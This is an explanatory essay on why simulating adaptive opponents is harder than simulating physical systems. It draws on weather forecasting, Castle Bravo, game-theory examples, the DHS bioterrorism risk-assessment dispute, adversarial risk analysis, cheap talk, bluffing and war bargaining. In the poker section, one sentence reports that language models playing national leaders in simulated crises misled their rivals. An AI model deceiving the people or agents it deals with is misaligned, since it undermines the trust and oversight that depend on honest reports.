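# Why simulating adaptive opponents is harder than simulating physical systems

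## What makes a simulation trustworthy

A simulation is a model run forward step by step to show what would follow from given starting conditions and choices. Engineers simulate a bridge under load before they build it, meteorologists simulate the atmosphere, and military staffs simulate campaigns. Publishing a weather forecast doesn't change the storm, but a forecast of an enemy's attack may change the attack once the defenders act on it. Suppose analysts correctly work out that the enemy will cross a river at the northern bridge. The defenders reinforce that bridge, the enemy notices and crosses in the south instead, and the forecast that was right when the analysts wrote it is now wrong.

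An adaptive opponent is a party whose aims conflict with yours and that chooses its actions based on what you do or what it expects you to do. Examples include burglars, poker players, rival firms and armies. A flooding river can be dangerous, but it isn't an adaptive opponent because it has no aims.

A guard has two sites to protect but can stand at only one. If the danger is a flood, a good forecast of which site the water will reach solves the guard's problem. Such a forecast helps very little against a thief who can see where the guard is standing, because the thief's choice depends on the guard's. Looking first at why people trust the flood simulation helps show what is missing in the thief's case.

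### Verification and validation

Specialists assess a simulation through verification and validation. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) sets out the standard definitions. Verification means checking whether the program solves its equations correctly. This doesn't require real-world data, since a programmer can run the code on a problem with a known exact answer and see whether the two agree. Validation means checking whether the equations are the right ones by comparing the simulation's output with what the real system does. It concerns "the degree to which a model is an accurate representation of the real world", judged for the uses its makers intend. A flood model that is good enough for placing sandbags may be no good for designing a dam.

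The same report separates validation from calibration. Structural engineers often do not know how stiff a structure's joints are, so they adjust the stiffness in the model until its vibrations match those in a test. This is a sensible way to estimate stiffness, but the model is validated only if it also matches data they did not use to tune it.

Physical laws stay the same between when a model is tested and when it is used, and most of the other reasons to trust a physical simulation follow from this. An engineer can measure the strength of a steel in a laboratory and use the result in a model of a bridge elsewhere. Modellers can compare their output with many past cases, because those cases obeyed the same laws as the next one will. And since nobody knows the starting state exactly, they can run the model from slightly different starting points and see how much the results vary.

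Nobody can test some physical events at full scale. Oberkampf and colleagues list several, including the catastrophic failure of a nuclear plant's containment building and a nuclear weapon in a transport accident. Analysts must instead build confidence in their simulations from experiments on parts and simpler assemblies. But the concrete in those experiments still follows the same physical laws as the concrete in a real accident.

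### The weather as a worked case

Weather is a good test of these ideas because it is a hard case. The atmosphere is chaotic, so two nearly identical states diverge until they have nothing in common beyond the season.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical study of AI weather models, puts the doubling time of their forecast errors at roughly 33 to 37 hours, in line with classical estimates. A forecast becomes worthless when its error is so large that it is no better than a guess from the calendar. If the starting error is 1% of that size and doubles every 35 hours, the forecast becomes worthless after about 6.6 doublings, or 233 hours, which is just short of ten days. With instruments ten times better, the starting error would be 0.1% and the forecast would last about ten doublings, or fourteen and a half days, a gain of less than five days.

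The 1% is an illustration, but the result is close to the real one. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites a 2019 finding by Zhang and colleagues that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend forecast skill in the middle latitudes to about fifteen days.

By this arithmetic alone, forecasts could be extended without limit, since each further tenfold improvement would add another five days. Small features of the weather impose a limit. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors at small scales grow faster than errors at large ones and then spread to larger scales. If an error doubles in an hour, halving it adds only one hour to the forecast. Each refinement of the measurements therefore adds less time than the one before, and the total stays finite. Meteorologists usually put it at about two weeks. Vonich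 and Hakim trace that figure to work by Charney and colleagues in 1966, which used an early model whose errors doubled only every five days. Later and better models gave nearly the same figure, perhaps partly by luck.

Vonich and Hakim dispute the limit of about two weeks on weather forecasting. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state of GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, until its forecast fitted the weather that followed as closely as possible. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and in a smaller set of longer runs the forecasts kept some skill to day 33. But the method works only when the later weather is already known. It also seems to correct for GraphCast's faults as well as for errors in the observations, because the same starting states reduced the error of a second model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21% at best. It is not yet known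 whether anyone can find such starting states in real time, and for working forecasters, skill still fades at around two weeks.

Forecasters can check their predictions against the weather every day, a test that strategists mostly lack. The usual score, the anomaly correlation, measures how well the pattern of predicted departures from normal across the map matches the departures that occurred. A perfect match scores 1 and no match scores 0. Forecasters consider the predicted positions of large weather systems useless when the score is below 0.6. According to the user guide of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the centre's single forecast typically falls to 0.6 around day eight or nine. The average of its ensemble, a set of runs from slightly different starting points, reaches that level around day ten. The meteorologist Cliff Mass (2026) gives similar figures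 for the American model, eight days for the single run and ten for the ensemble, and about eleven days for the European forecasts. He recalls that thirty years ago responsible forecasters would have dismissed any forecast beyond four or five days.

Forecasters can also test an ensemble's estimate of uncertainty by comparing the scatter of its runs with the actual error. The forecast should be unreliable when the runs scatter widely and good when they stay close together, so over many days the scatter should match the error. ECMWF publishes the results of this test, including the failures. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports a very good match for the large-scale pressure pattern about five kilometres up. For temperature lower down, the scatter was too narrow, and more so than in previous years.

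This scoring has mattered more since 2025, because in February of that year ECMWF put into service AIFS, an AI model that learns from a reconstruction of past weather and does not solve the equations of fluid motion. An ensemble version followed in July. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that AIFS errors several days ahead are typically 5 to 15% smaller than those of the centre's physics-based model, and that its rain forecasts are better by the equivalent of half a day to a day of lead time. It also places tropical cyclones more accurately, though it makes them too weak. For scale, *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) shows that errors in the physics-based model's five-day forecasts of temperature at an altitude of about 1.5 kilometres have fallen by 40% since 1985, and that AIFS reduces them by a further 10%. ECMWF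 upgraded both systems in May 2026.

The case for trusting AIFS rests almost entirely on validation, because the model has no laws of physics built in to justify its forecasts. Validation can support that case because forecasts can be compared every day with new observations of the atmosphere, which does not change in response to the results. Haiden and colleagues note that the lead of AI models over the physics-based one tends to shrink unless their developers retrain them on more recent data, but the weather is not adapting to AIFS.

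### Castle Bravo

Predictions about physical systems have also gone badly wrong. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a thermonuclear device at Bikini in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, but the device produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

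The usual explanation is that the designers left out a process. Fast neutrons striking lithium-7, the isotope that makes up most natural lithium, produce tritium, which adds fuel to the fusion reaction. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* likewise blames an underestimate of what the lithium fuel would contribute. This explanation is somewhat plausible on the surface, because physicists sharply revised their estimate of the reaction's likelihood that year. A March 1954 paper estimated the chance of the reaction, for one of its channels, at 50 millibarns, a unit that measures how large a target the nucleus presents. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate for tritium production of 325 millibarns, give or take 75.

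The lithium-7 explanation appears to be false, though it would have been an ideal example of a missing process. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) reports that modern calculations at Los Alamos show lithium-7 contributing little to the yield. The result surprised Bates and Chadwick enough that they asked the rival laboratory at Livermore for an independent check, and its codes gave similar results. They suspect some other deficiency, perhaps in the equations describing how the materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, but concede that the real reason may never be fully understood.

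The physical calculation was off by a factor of about two, with grave consequences, and seventy years later experts still cannot say why. A physical model can stay wrong, and its makers can sincerely misdiagnose the error. But investigators can still study the same physics. The modern value for the lithium reaction is 302 millibarns, well within the range Los Alamos gave in July 1954, because the nucleus has not changed. Two laboratories could simulate the same explosion with better codes and rule out an explanation that specialists had repeated for decades. Someone investigating a surprise attack from 1954 cannot do the same, because the staff who planned it are gone and their successors have read about it, which may change how they plan.

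### What an opponent adds

In *The Human Use of Human Beings: Cybernetics and Society*, Norbert Wiener (1954) distinguished two devils. The Augustinian devil is disorder and our own ignorance, which may take all our resources to uncover but then stays uncovered. The Manichaean devil is an opponent who wants to win. He keeps his policy secret, bluffs, and changes the policy when he sees that we are beginning to work it out. A physicist faces the first devil and can take as long as the work needs, without fear that nature will discover the method and change its behaviour. A chess player faces the second and is "governed more by his worst moments than by his best moments", because an alert adversary will punish a single mistake. Wiener thought that scientists' habit of treating their opponent as honourable served them well in research but made them easy to dupe in war and politics.

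Allowing a simulated opponent to adapt can reverse a simulation's result. *New Paradigms and New Challenges* (Davis, 2005) describes a study in which two combat models estimated how many enemy aircraft would be shot down as the United States deployed more batteries of Patriot air-defence missiles. The number rose with every battery in one model but fell in the other, which allowed the attacker to change strategy. When the American sectors became well protected, that attacker went after the allied sectors instead. Better data on the missiles would not have settled the disagreement, because the models differed in how they assumed the attacker would respond to the added batteries.

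The second model was not necessarily right either. Its attacker followed a decision rule that a modeller had written, and showing that a real air commander would follow the same rule is a separate and much harder task. *Sic Semper Simulation* (Page, Thompson and Koehler, 2021) relays a warning against treating the outcomes of military campaign simulations as predictive. Wargames with human players are no easier to validate.

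The claim to be tested is that adaptive opponents are harder to simulate because, unlike physical systems, they can choose their behaviour in view of the model. Physical systems can also be hard to simulate, since some are chaotic, like the weather, and others are poorly understood by the people who model them, as Castle Bravo was by its designers. But an adaptive opponent can also react to the move a simulation recommends, deceive the people who collect its data, learn from each encounter so that old cases stop being a guide to new ones, and anticipate what the other side has learned from the simulation.

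## An opponent who reacts

In *On War*, written largely in the 1820s, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz argued that war differs from the mechanical arts because a commander directs his will at an animate object that reacts, rather than at inanimate material. He complained that earlier theorists had considered only material things, such as weapons, fortifications and the organisation of armies, and had treated war as the activity of only one side.

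Some physical systems also respond to what people do. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room cools and off when it warms, which engineers call feedback. But it follows a fixed rule, so an engineer can measure the two switching temperatures and simulate the house and thermostat together as one physical system. Even if a tenant keeps the heating off all winter by holding a lamp to the sensor, the thermostat's rule stays the same. An opponent chooses its responses to serve an aim, so when one stops working, it looks for another. For example, a burglar who finds the front door guarded every night tries the back door.

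The distinction between adaptive opponents and physical systems is not perfectly sharp, because an army that sticks to its doctrine can be as predictable as a thermostat for a while. An enemy who has worked out the doctrine can exploit it, but doing so gives the army a reason to change it.

### Strategies and paths

A storm forecast describes one course of events, or several with a probability for each. Defenders facing an opponent need to forecast its strategy, the complete rule for what it does in every situation it may meet, because they want to know what it would do under each choice open to them. An engineer also wants to know what a flood would do with and without a new wall, but can work out both answers from the same laws of flow. Defenders have no such laws for predicting how a thief would respond to their choices.

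Suppose the guard has two sites to protect, A and B, and the thief can see where the guard is standing. The thief has four possible strategies: always go to A, always go to B, go to the guarded site, or go to the unguarded one. If the guard has stood at A every night for a year and every theft has happened at B, the record fits two of these strategies. If the thief always goes to B, the guard can stop the thefts by moving there. If the thief goes to whichever site is unguarded, moving the guard to B will send the thief to A. Another year of the same records wouldn't show which explanation is right, so the only way to find out is to move the guard.

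As the number of sites grows, the number of strategies grows much faster than the number of outcomes. With ten sites, a night can turn out in 100 ways, since the guard and the thief can each choose any of the ten. But the thief has ten billion strategies, because a strategy picks a site for each of the guard's ten possible positions. Knowing what the thief wants rules out most of them, which is why much of the work on modelling opponents concerns their aims.

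A successful attack causes a loss of 100 at site A and 60 at site B, and a guard stops any attack on the site where he stands. If 80% of attacks fall on A wherever the guard is, guarding A leaves only the 20% that fall on B, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 60 = 12 per attack. Guarding B would leave an expected loss of 0.8 × 100 = 80. But if the attacker sees the guard at A and attacks B instead, the loss is 60, five times the forecast.

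In this case the fixed percentages still put the guard in the right place, because an attacker who saw him at B would go to A and the defenders would lose 100. They can lose less than 60 on average if the guard chooses his position at random and stays out of sight until the attacker commits, as the section on equilibrium strategies explains. But the fixed percentages can lead to wrong decisions about other things, such as whether to add a second guard at B. Under those percentages he would save only 12 per attack, but against an attacker who reacts he would save 60. If he cost 30, defenders who relied on the percentages would wrongly decide against him.

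The calculation can also put the guard in the wrong place. If only 30% of past attacks had been on A, the expected loss would be 30 for guarding B and 42 for guarding A, so the guard would go to B. An attacker who reacts would then attack A, and the loss would be 100.

The 80% may be a result of earlier defences. If the guard used to stand at B on four nights out of five, a thief who always chose the unguarded site would have attacked A 80% of the time. That figure would be accurate for those nights, but however much data supported it, it would stop being true once the guard relied on it and moved to A permanently.

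### How hard the calculation is

A second argument that opponents are harder to simulate comes from computer science. Once modellers have fixed the laws and starting state of a physical system, the computing needed to simulate it grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A ten-day weather forecast takes about twice as much computing as a five-day one on the same grid.

To find a forced win in a game, a player needs a first move that leaves a winning second move against every possible reply. That second move must in turn leave a winning third move against every reply, and so on to the end of the game. With ten options at every turn, two turns give 100 lines of play and ten turns give ten billion. Good programs skip many of these lines, but in the worst case the number they must check still grows exponentially.

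Computer scientists study this in a simple game called a quantified Boolean formula. Two players take turns setting variables to true or false. The first player wins if a given logical formula comes out true, and the second wins if it comes out false. In the guard's problem, *x* is the guard's site, *y* is the thief's, and the guard wins if *x* equals *y*. The winner depends on the order of the moves, even though the formula stays the same. If the guard chooses first, the thief sees the choice, picks the other value and wins. If the thief chooses first, the guard picks the same value and wins.

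Working out who wins such games in general is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, with no limit on time. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class, so a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. Computer scientists know of no such method, and most expect that none exists.

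Planning against nature can be as hard as planning against an opponent. Christos Papadimitriou showed this in "Games against Nature" (1985). He replaced the second player with coin tosses and asked whether the first player can make the formula come out true with more than a given probability. This problem is PSPACE-complete, like the two-player version. In the worst case, then, a farmer planning many seasons of planting under uncertain rain faces as hard a problem as a player with a cunning rival. For some problems of this kind, even approximating the answer closely is just as hard.

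Papadimitriou's result shows that it is unfair to compare running a physical system forward, which takes little computation and involves no decisions, with finding the best plan against an opponent. Finding the best plan takes a lot of computation against chance too.

The computational argument still holds for checking a proposed plan. To find out how often a plan succeeds against chance, an analyst can run it 10,000 times with random events and will usually get the answer to within about one percentage point, however many possible sequences of events there are. Random trials are much less useful against an opponent. Suppose a plan works against every sequence of replies except one in a million. Ten thousand random trials have a 99% chance of missing the fatal sequence, and the plan will then look perfect. An opponent who finds that sequence can use it every time, whereas weather that ruins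 a farmer's plan does so only by chance.

Those trials are only as accurate as the probabilities they use. A farmer can estimate the chance of a dry summer from decades of rainfall records, and planting a different crop doesn't change that chance. The guard's 80% wasn't stable in this way. So getting the information a modeller needs is a bigger difficulty than the amount of computing.

### The dispute over bioterrorism

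After 2001, the choice between modelling an attacker with fixed probabilities and modelling one who reacts became a practical matter in the United States. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 disease agents by the risk that terrorists would release them. The assessment used an event tree, a branching diagram of possible events from the decision to attack through to the casualties (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, 2008). Experts gave each branch a probability, including the terrorists' choice of target and pathogen, as they would for an earthquake or a reactor failure. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that scenario.

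This method, probabilistic risk assessment, was developed in the nuclear industry. Battelle, the contractor that built the model, told reviewers in August 2006 that extending the method from reactor accidents to bioterrorism was "in general straightforward", according to slides that DHS (2008) released.

In 2008, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that nobody base decisions on the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) biological threat risk assessment until DHS had corrected it. The committee found mathematical errors and disease models that needed data nobody had, but its central complaint was about how the assessment treated terrorists. For an adversary who watches American defences and adjusts, the committee wrote, the probability of choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". A later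 chapter of its report, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, adds that the probabilities DHS gave to terrorists' choices did not depend on how much harm each choice would do.

Parnell and colleagues illustrate the problem using the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts using an event tree would have given one small probability to the World Trade Center being the target and another to airliners being the weapon. Multiplying these together, and then by the number of deaths, would have made the risk look insignificant.

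This argument is incomplete as stated, because multiplying small probabilities is correct when the probabilities are right. The error comes from spreading probability over options that the attacker will not treat as equals. Suppose there are 10,000 combinations of target and weapon, one of which would kill 3,000 people and the rest one person each. If experts spread the probability evenly, the expected toll of an attack is about 1.3 deaths. If the attacker can identify the worst combination and carry it out, the toll is 3,000.

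The committee offered three replacements, each of which works out the terrorists' choices from their aims. The first turns the event tree into a decision tree, in which the terrorist takes the most damaging branch at each choice. The second has three stages. The defender makes investments that the attacker can see, the attacker picks the attack that does the most damage given those investments, and the defender then limits the damage with the resources the investments provided. Analysts look for the investments that make the worst outcome least damaging. In the guard example, the worst outcome is 60 with the guard at A and 100 with the guard at B, so the method places the guard at A and gives the correct loss of 60. The third treats the conflict as a game in which the losses are uncertain.

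All of this depends on knowing what the attacker wants. The committee assumed that terrorists seek to maximise what the defender seeks to minimise, and cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence. It noted that if the terrorists want something else, the defender will do better than the calculation suggests. The assumption is therefore safe for estimating the worst case, but it may be wasteful, since money spent against an attack that nobody wants to make is unavailable for other defences. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) later modelled bioterrorism with adversaries who observe weaknesses and adapt their plans.

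DHS responded by commissioning a defence from Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, two specialists in risk analysis, who also polled seven experts. In their letter of May 2008, which DHS released, they reported that five of the seven agreed that event trees are useful for analysing terrorism. The other two had reservations about relying on event trees alone, but they wanted to add other methods rather than drop probabilities. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the experts were judging the method in general and may not have known the 2006 assessment.

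Von Winterfeldt and Ezell's main argument is better than the poll. They argued that every probability depends on some state of knowledge, so experts can estimate the chance of each attack given current defences and revise the estimates when the defences change. They saw "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorists and natural hazards. They also pointed out that no one had yet shown the value of rival methods, such as the committee's decision trees.

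They are right that a probability can depend on the defences in place. But a defender choosing between defences needs the attack probabilities under every option. The guard, for example, needs one set of percentages for standing at A and another for standing at B. An expert who supplies both has forecast the thief's strategy, which is what the critics wanted. If the expert supplies percentages only for the current defences, the defender still lacks the information needed to decide whether to change them.

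### When the attacker knows more

Ezell and others repeated the claim of no fundamental difference in a 2010 journal article. Brown and Cox replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that well-calibrated experts can give good probabilities and still recommend a bad defence. In their main example, the attacker only has to learn something before he acts; he doesn't have to see the defences or read the risk assessment.

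An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and that a success with either would kill a million people if the defender had not prepared for it. The attacker wants only to succeed. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts the deaths from a success to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts them to 200,000. A defender using conventional analysis predicts plan B, since it is more likely to work, and spends the whole budget preparing for it.

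But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case he carries it out. Otherwise he turns to plan A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Heavy preparation for B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. The table gives the expected deaths under each defence, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures. In the last row, the attacker chooses A if he finds that both plans would work.

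| What the attacker can find out | Prepare for A | Prepare for B | Split the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes his choice | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The conventional answer is best in the first row but wrong in the other two. The defender often cannot know which row applies, because that depends on the attacker's research. Brown and Cox therefore recommend a robust choice, meaning the one whose worst expected loss is smallest. In this example, the robust choice is to split the budget, which keeps expected deaths to at most 144,000 in every row. If the attacker has learnt nothing useful, however, splitting the budget leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than the best choice would.

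Past attacks can mislead a defender for a similar reason. In another of the paper's invented examples, type A attacks have succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks only 11%, but this is because the attackers have sent nearly all their elite members on type A attacks. Elite attackers succeed 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary ones 5% with A and 10% with B. Type B works about twice as well for either group, so if the defender strengthens the defences against A and the attackers switch to B, their success rate will roughly double. The defender's figures were accurate, but they depended on how the attackers had assigned their people, and the new defences gave the attackers a reason to change that.

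### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis, which Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) set out in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, lies between using fixed percentages and assuming a perfectly informed enemy. Game theory normally assumes that each side knows what the other wants and believes, or at least that both share the same starting beliefs about it. *Insider threat modeling* (2019), which applies adversarial risk analysis to disloyal employees, calls that assumption unrealistic and says ordinary risk analysis cannot model an adversary's strategic thinking. Adversarial risk analysis takes the point of view of one player, who is unsure about the other.

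*Adversarial risk analysis* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2022) describes how a defender can plan against an attacker. The defender first assigns probabilities to the attacker's aims, resources, beliefs and way of reasoning, then solves the problem from the attacker's point of view. Because the aims are uncertain, the solution is a probability for each attack instead of a single prediction. The defender then chooses the option that minimises the expected loss.

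The guard can do this by hand. Suppose the thief will see where the guard stands, but the guard doesn't know what the goods are worth to the thief. He thinks the value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 at A and anything from 0 to 60 at B, and that the thief won't take the risk for less than 20. If the guard stands at A, the thief attacks B with a probability of two thirds, the chance that the goods there are worth more than 20 to him, and the expected loss is 40. If the guard stands at B, the thief attacks A with a probability of 80%, and the expected loss is 80, so the guard should stand at A. The probability of an attack on each site is now an output of the analysis, as the National Research Council wanted, and it changes when the guard moves.

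*Adversarial Risk Analysis: The Somali Pirates Case* (2013) applies the method to a shipowner who chooses how to protect a ship, pirates who then decide whether to attack, and the owner's response. The probabilities of the pirates' choices come from a model of their thinking. *Defender-Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (2016) presents a related method that assumes the defender is rational but does not assume that attackers maximise their expected gain.

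The method takes a lot of computation on larger problems. The defender's decision model grows exponentially with the number of choices and uncertain events, and the model of the adversary's decision usually does too. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) reports finding no general-purpose algorithm for models of this form.

A more serious worry is the source of the starting probabilities. Aims probably change more slowly than targets, so a model built on aims might predict that a thief will switch sites. But the guard's range of 0 to 60 was a guess, and a different guess would have given a different loss. Large terrorist attacks are also too rare to provide much of a check on such guesses.

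The statistician David Banks, who served on the National Research Council committee and helped devise adversarial risk analysis, gave an example of this sensitivity in a 2008 talk, *Adversarial Risk Analysis (at DHS)*. In 2002 the United States had to decide how to prepare for a smallpox attack. The options ran from stockpiling vaccine, through better disease surveillance and vaccinating first responders, to vaccinating nearly everyone. Since the costs were uncertain, the analysts drew 100 random sets of costs and found the best option for each.

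When they prepared for the worst attack, vaccinating nearly everyone was most often the best defence, in 39 of the 100 sets. They then minimised the expected loss, using their own guesses at the chance of an attack under each defence. No intelligence analyst working on smallpox had contributed to these guesses, which included a 95% chance of no attack if the country only stockpiled vaccine. Stockpiling was best in 99 sets. When the guesses were revised, lowering that 95% to 70% and changing the other figures too, stockpiling was best in only 15 sets and vaccinating first responders led with 40.

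## An opponent who hides and deceives

The guard's records of past thefts could mislead him even though they were accurate. An opponent can also tamper with the evidence. A defender may be wrong about where an attack will come because he lacks information (ignorance), because his instruments err at random (noise), or because someone has deliberately misled him (deception). Weather forecasters face ignorance and noise, since there are gaps between their instruments and small errors in each one, but they don't face deception.

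### Noise and deception in numbers

Suppose the guard's two sites now hold goods of equal value and the thief is equally likely to attack either. A sensor points to the right site 80% of the time, and its errors are random. When it points to A, the guard's belief that A is the target should rise from 0.5 to 0.8. If three such sensors err independently and all point to A, his belief should rise to 0.98. With five such sensors, the majority will be right 94% of the time. Combining readings this way fails if the sensors share a fault. For example, five thermometers in the same patch of sun will all read high. But an engineer can look for a shared fault by testing the thermometers against a known temperature.

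Now suppose the thief controls the sensor. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. If the sensor were right more than half the time, the guard would follow it, and the thief would do better to make it point to the wrong site. If it were wrong more than half the time, the guard would go to the opposite site, and the thief would do better to make it accurate. The game is in equilibrium, with neither side having a reason to change, only when the sensor is right exactly half the time. The signal then carries no information, and the guard's belief stays at 0.5.

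A guard who still trusts a sensor the thief controls does worse than a guard with no sensor. The thief makes it point to the wrong site every night, so the guard never catches him, though he would have caught him half the time by choosing a site with a coin toss. Extra sensors don't help if the thief controls them all. Three false readings leave the guard 98% sure that the thief is at site A when he is at site B.

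The guard may not know whether the thief has tampered with the sensor. If there is a 20% chance that he has, and he always makes it give a false reading, the sensor is right 64% of the time and still worth following. It stops being worth following when the chance of tampering reaches 37.5%. Above that level, a thief who always falsified the reading would help the guard, who could do the opposite of what the sensor indicated. If the chance of tampering is one half, a thief who controls the sensor does best to let it give a true reading one time in five.

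### When messages can be believed

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and the receiver cannot verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such messages can convey when the sender and receiver want somewhat different things.

For example, suppose a site manager knows how many guards the site needs, from 0 to 100, and always wants ten more than that. Headquarters wants to send the right number and at first thinks every number equally likely. If headquarters believed exact figures, the manager would add ten, so it can't believe them. But it can believe a report of "fewer than 30" or "more than 30", and it responds by sending 15 or 65 guards, the midpoints of the two ranges. A manager who needs exactly 30 wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Managers who need fewer than 30 prefer 15, and those who need more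 prefer 65, so none of them gains by lying. If the manager wanted 25 extra guards instead of ten, headquarters couldn't believe any report.

Sobel and Crawford showed that, under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the messages are more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* describes all equilibria of a zero-sum game, where the two sides' interests are directly opposed, as "payoff-equivalent to babbling", meaning that both sides do as well as they would if the messages had nothing to do with the facts.

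That result is guaranteed when interests are exactly opposed, but enemies usually share some interests, such as avoiding mutual ruin, so their messages may convey some information. Many signals also take effort or resources to fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats free lying and fully verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. A false radio message is near the free end, while moving a real armoured division to the wrong coast takes substantial resources. A signal that takes substantial resources can be informative to the defender, but an opponent may still find it worth faking.

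### Why good players bluff

A simple poker example shows how much bluffing a good strategy needs. Suppose there is $100 in the pot, and one player, the bettor, is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The other player has a middling hand and doesn't know which hand the bettor holds. If the bettor bets $100, the other player must either call, by matching the bet, or fold and give up the pot.

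The caller risks $100 to win $200, the pot plus the bet, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. A bluffer risks $100 to win the $100 pot, so bluffing breaks even if the other player calls half the time. These are the equilibrium frequencies. The bettor reaches the bluffing frequency by betting every good hand and half of the worthless ones.

With that strategy the bettor wins $75 on average. A bettor who never bluffs wins only $50 once the opponent notices, because the opponent folds to every bet and the good hands earn nothing beyond the pot. A bettor who always bluffs also wins only $50, because the opponent calls every time. The best strategy therefore includes some deception, even for a player who dislikes deceiving. Poker programs also learn to bluff by playing against themselves, and language models playing national leaders in simulated crises have misled their rivals,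 as later sections describe.

Unlike the thief's sensor, a bet carries some information here, because a failed bluff loses money. The chance that the bettor's hand is worthless falls from a half to a third once he bets. But even an observer who knew the bettor's strategy perfectly could not improve on that estimate without seeing the cards.

### Why rivals fight

Bluffing may also help explain why wars happen. War is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* what stops rational leaders from finding it.

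Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, adapts an example of Fearon's in which two states dispute $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning it all, and each pays $20. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

Fearon's main answer is that each state has private information about its strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Even a state that war would ruin gains by seeming eager to fight, because its rival will then demand less. The rival knows this and discounts such threats, so it sometimes presses a state that meant them, and the two go to war.

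Gartzke took the argument further. Each side's demands will already reflect whatever both sides can see, such as the size of their armies. These visible factors affect the terms of a settlement but can't explain why the two sides failed to reach one. War comes from a state misjudging its rival's resolve, and outside analysts normally know less about that resolve than the governments do. Statisticians call the part of the data that a model leaves unexplained the error term, hence Gartzke's title. He concluded that analysts may learn to predict crises, but will probably predict which crises become wars little better than chance.

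The coin toss doesn't follow from Gartzke's own example, however. Suppose one state's cost of fighting is secret and equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50, and the other state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. Gartzke has it demand $75, the most an average opponent would accept, so half of all opponents fight and the demanding state earns $52.50 on average. Its best demand is actually $65, which would earn it $54.50 on average and lead only 30% of opponents to fight. If the secret cost could be at most $40, the chance of war would be 25%, and if it could be at most $20, there would be no war. An analyst who knows the range of possible costs can therefore say a good deal about how likely war is.

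A narrower version of Gartzke's claim holds. The demanding state knows the odds of facing each type of opponent but not which type it faces, and an analyst with the same information doesn't know either. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain is also unsure but can improve the forecast with better instruments, whereas a state that profits from hiding its costs has a reason to thwart efforts to measure them.

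Private information is only one possible cause of war. UC San Diego's *The Causes of War* lists at least four that could affect fully rational states. One, which Fearon also stressed, is that a state may be unable to commit to a bargain. If a rival is growing stronger, a state may attack now because the rival can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Gartzke replied that if both sides could foresee how such a war would end, they would settle on those terms at the start. He made an exception for wars that could end only in one side's exhaustion, but argued that this prospect should itself deter both sides. His reply is not fully convincing, because fighting can destroy a rival's future strength, which no promise can do.

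Gartzke also assumed that leaders' beliefs are right on average. If leaders keep making the same mistake, an outsider who knows about the mistake may predict better than they do.

### Surprise attacks from 1914 to 1968

*Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969), a study of 168 battles from 16 wars, is the usual starting point for evidence of how often deception works in war. Whaley was arguing against Roberta Wohlstetter's influential account of Pearl Harbor. She held that the warnings had been lost in noise, or irrelevant information, and that only hindsight could pick them out. Whaley thought that the Japanese had deliberately misled the Americans, and that analysts who attribute all ambiguity to noise invite an enemy to manipulate them.

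Whaley's main figures cover 67 cases of strategic surprise or deception. Both were present in 49, surprise alone in 11 and deception alone in 7. Deception accompanied 82% of the surprises, and 88% of the deceptions came with surprise. Secrecy alone rarely explained a surprise, because some warnings nearly always leaked out. The deceiver therefore had to give the victim another way to interpret them.

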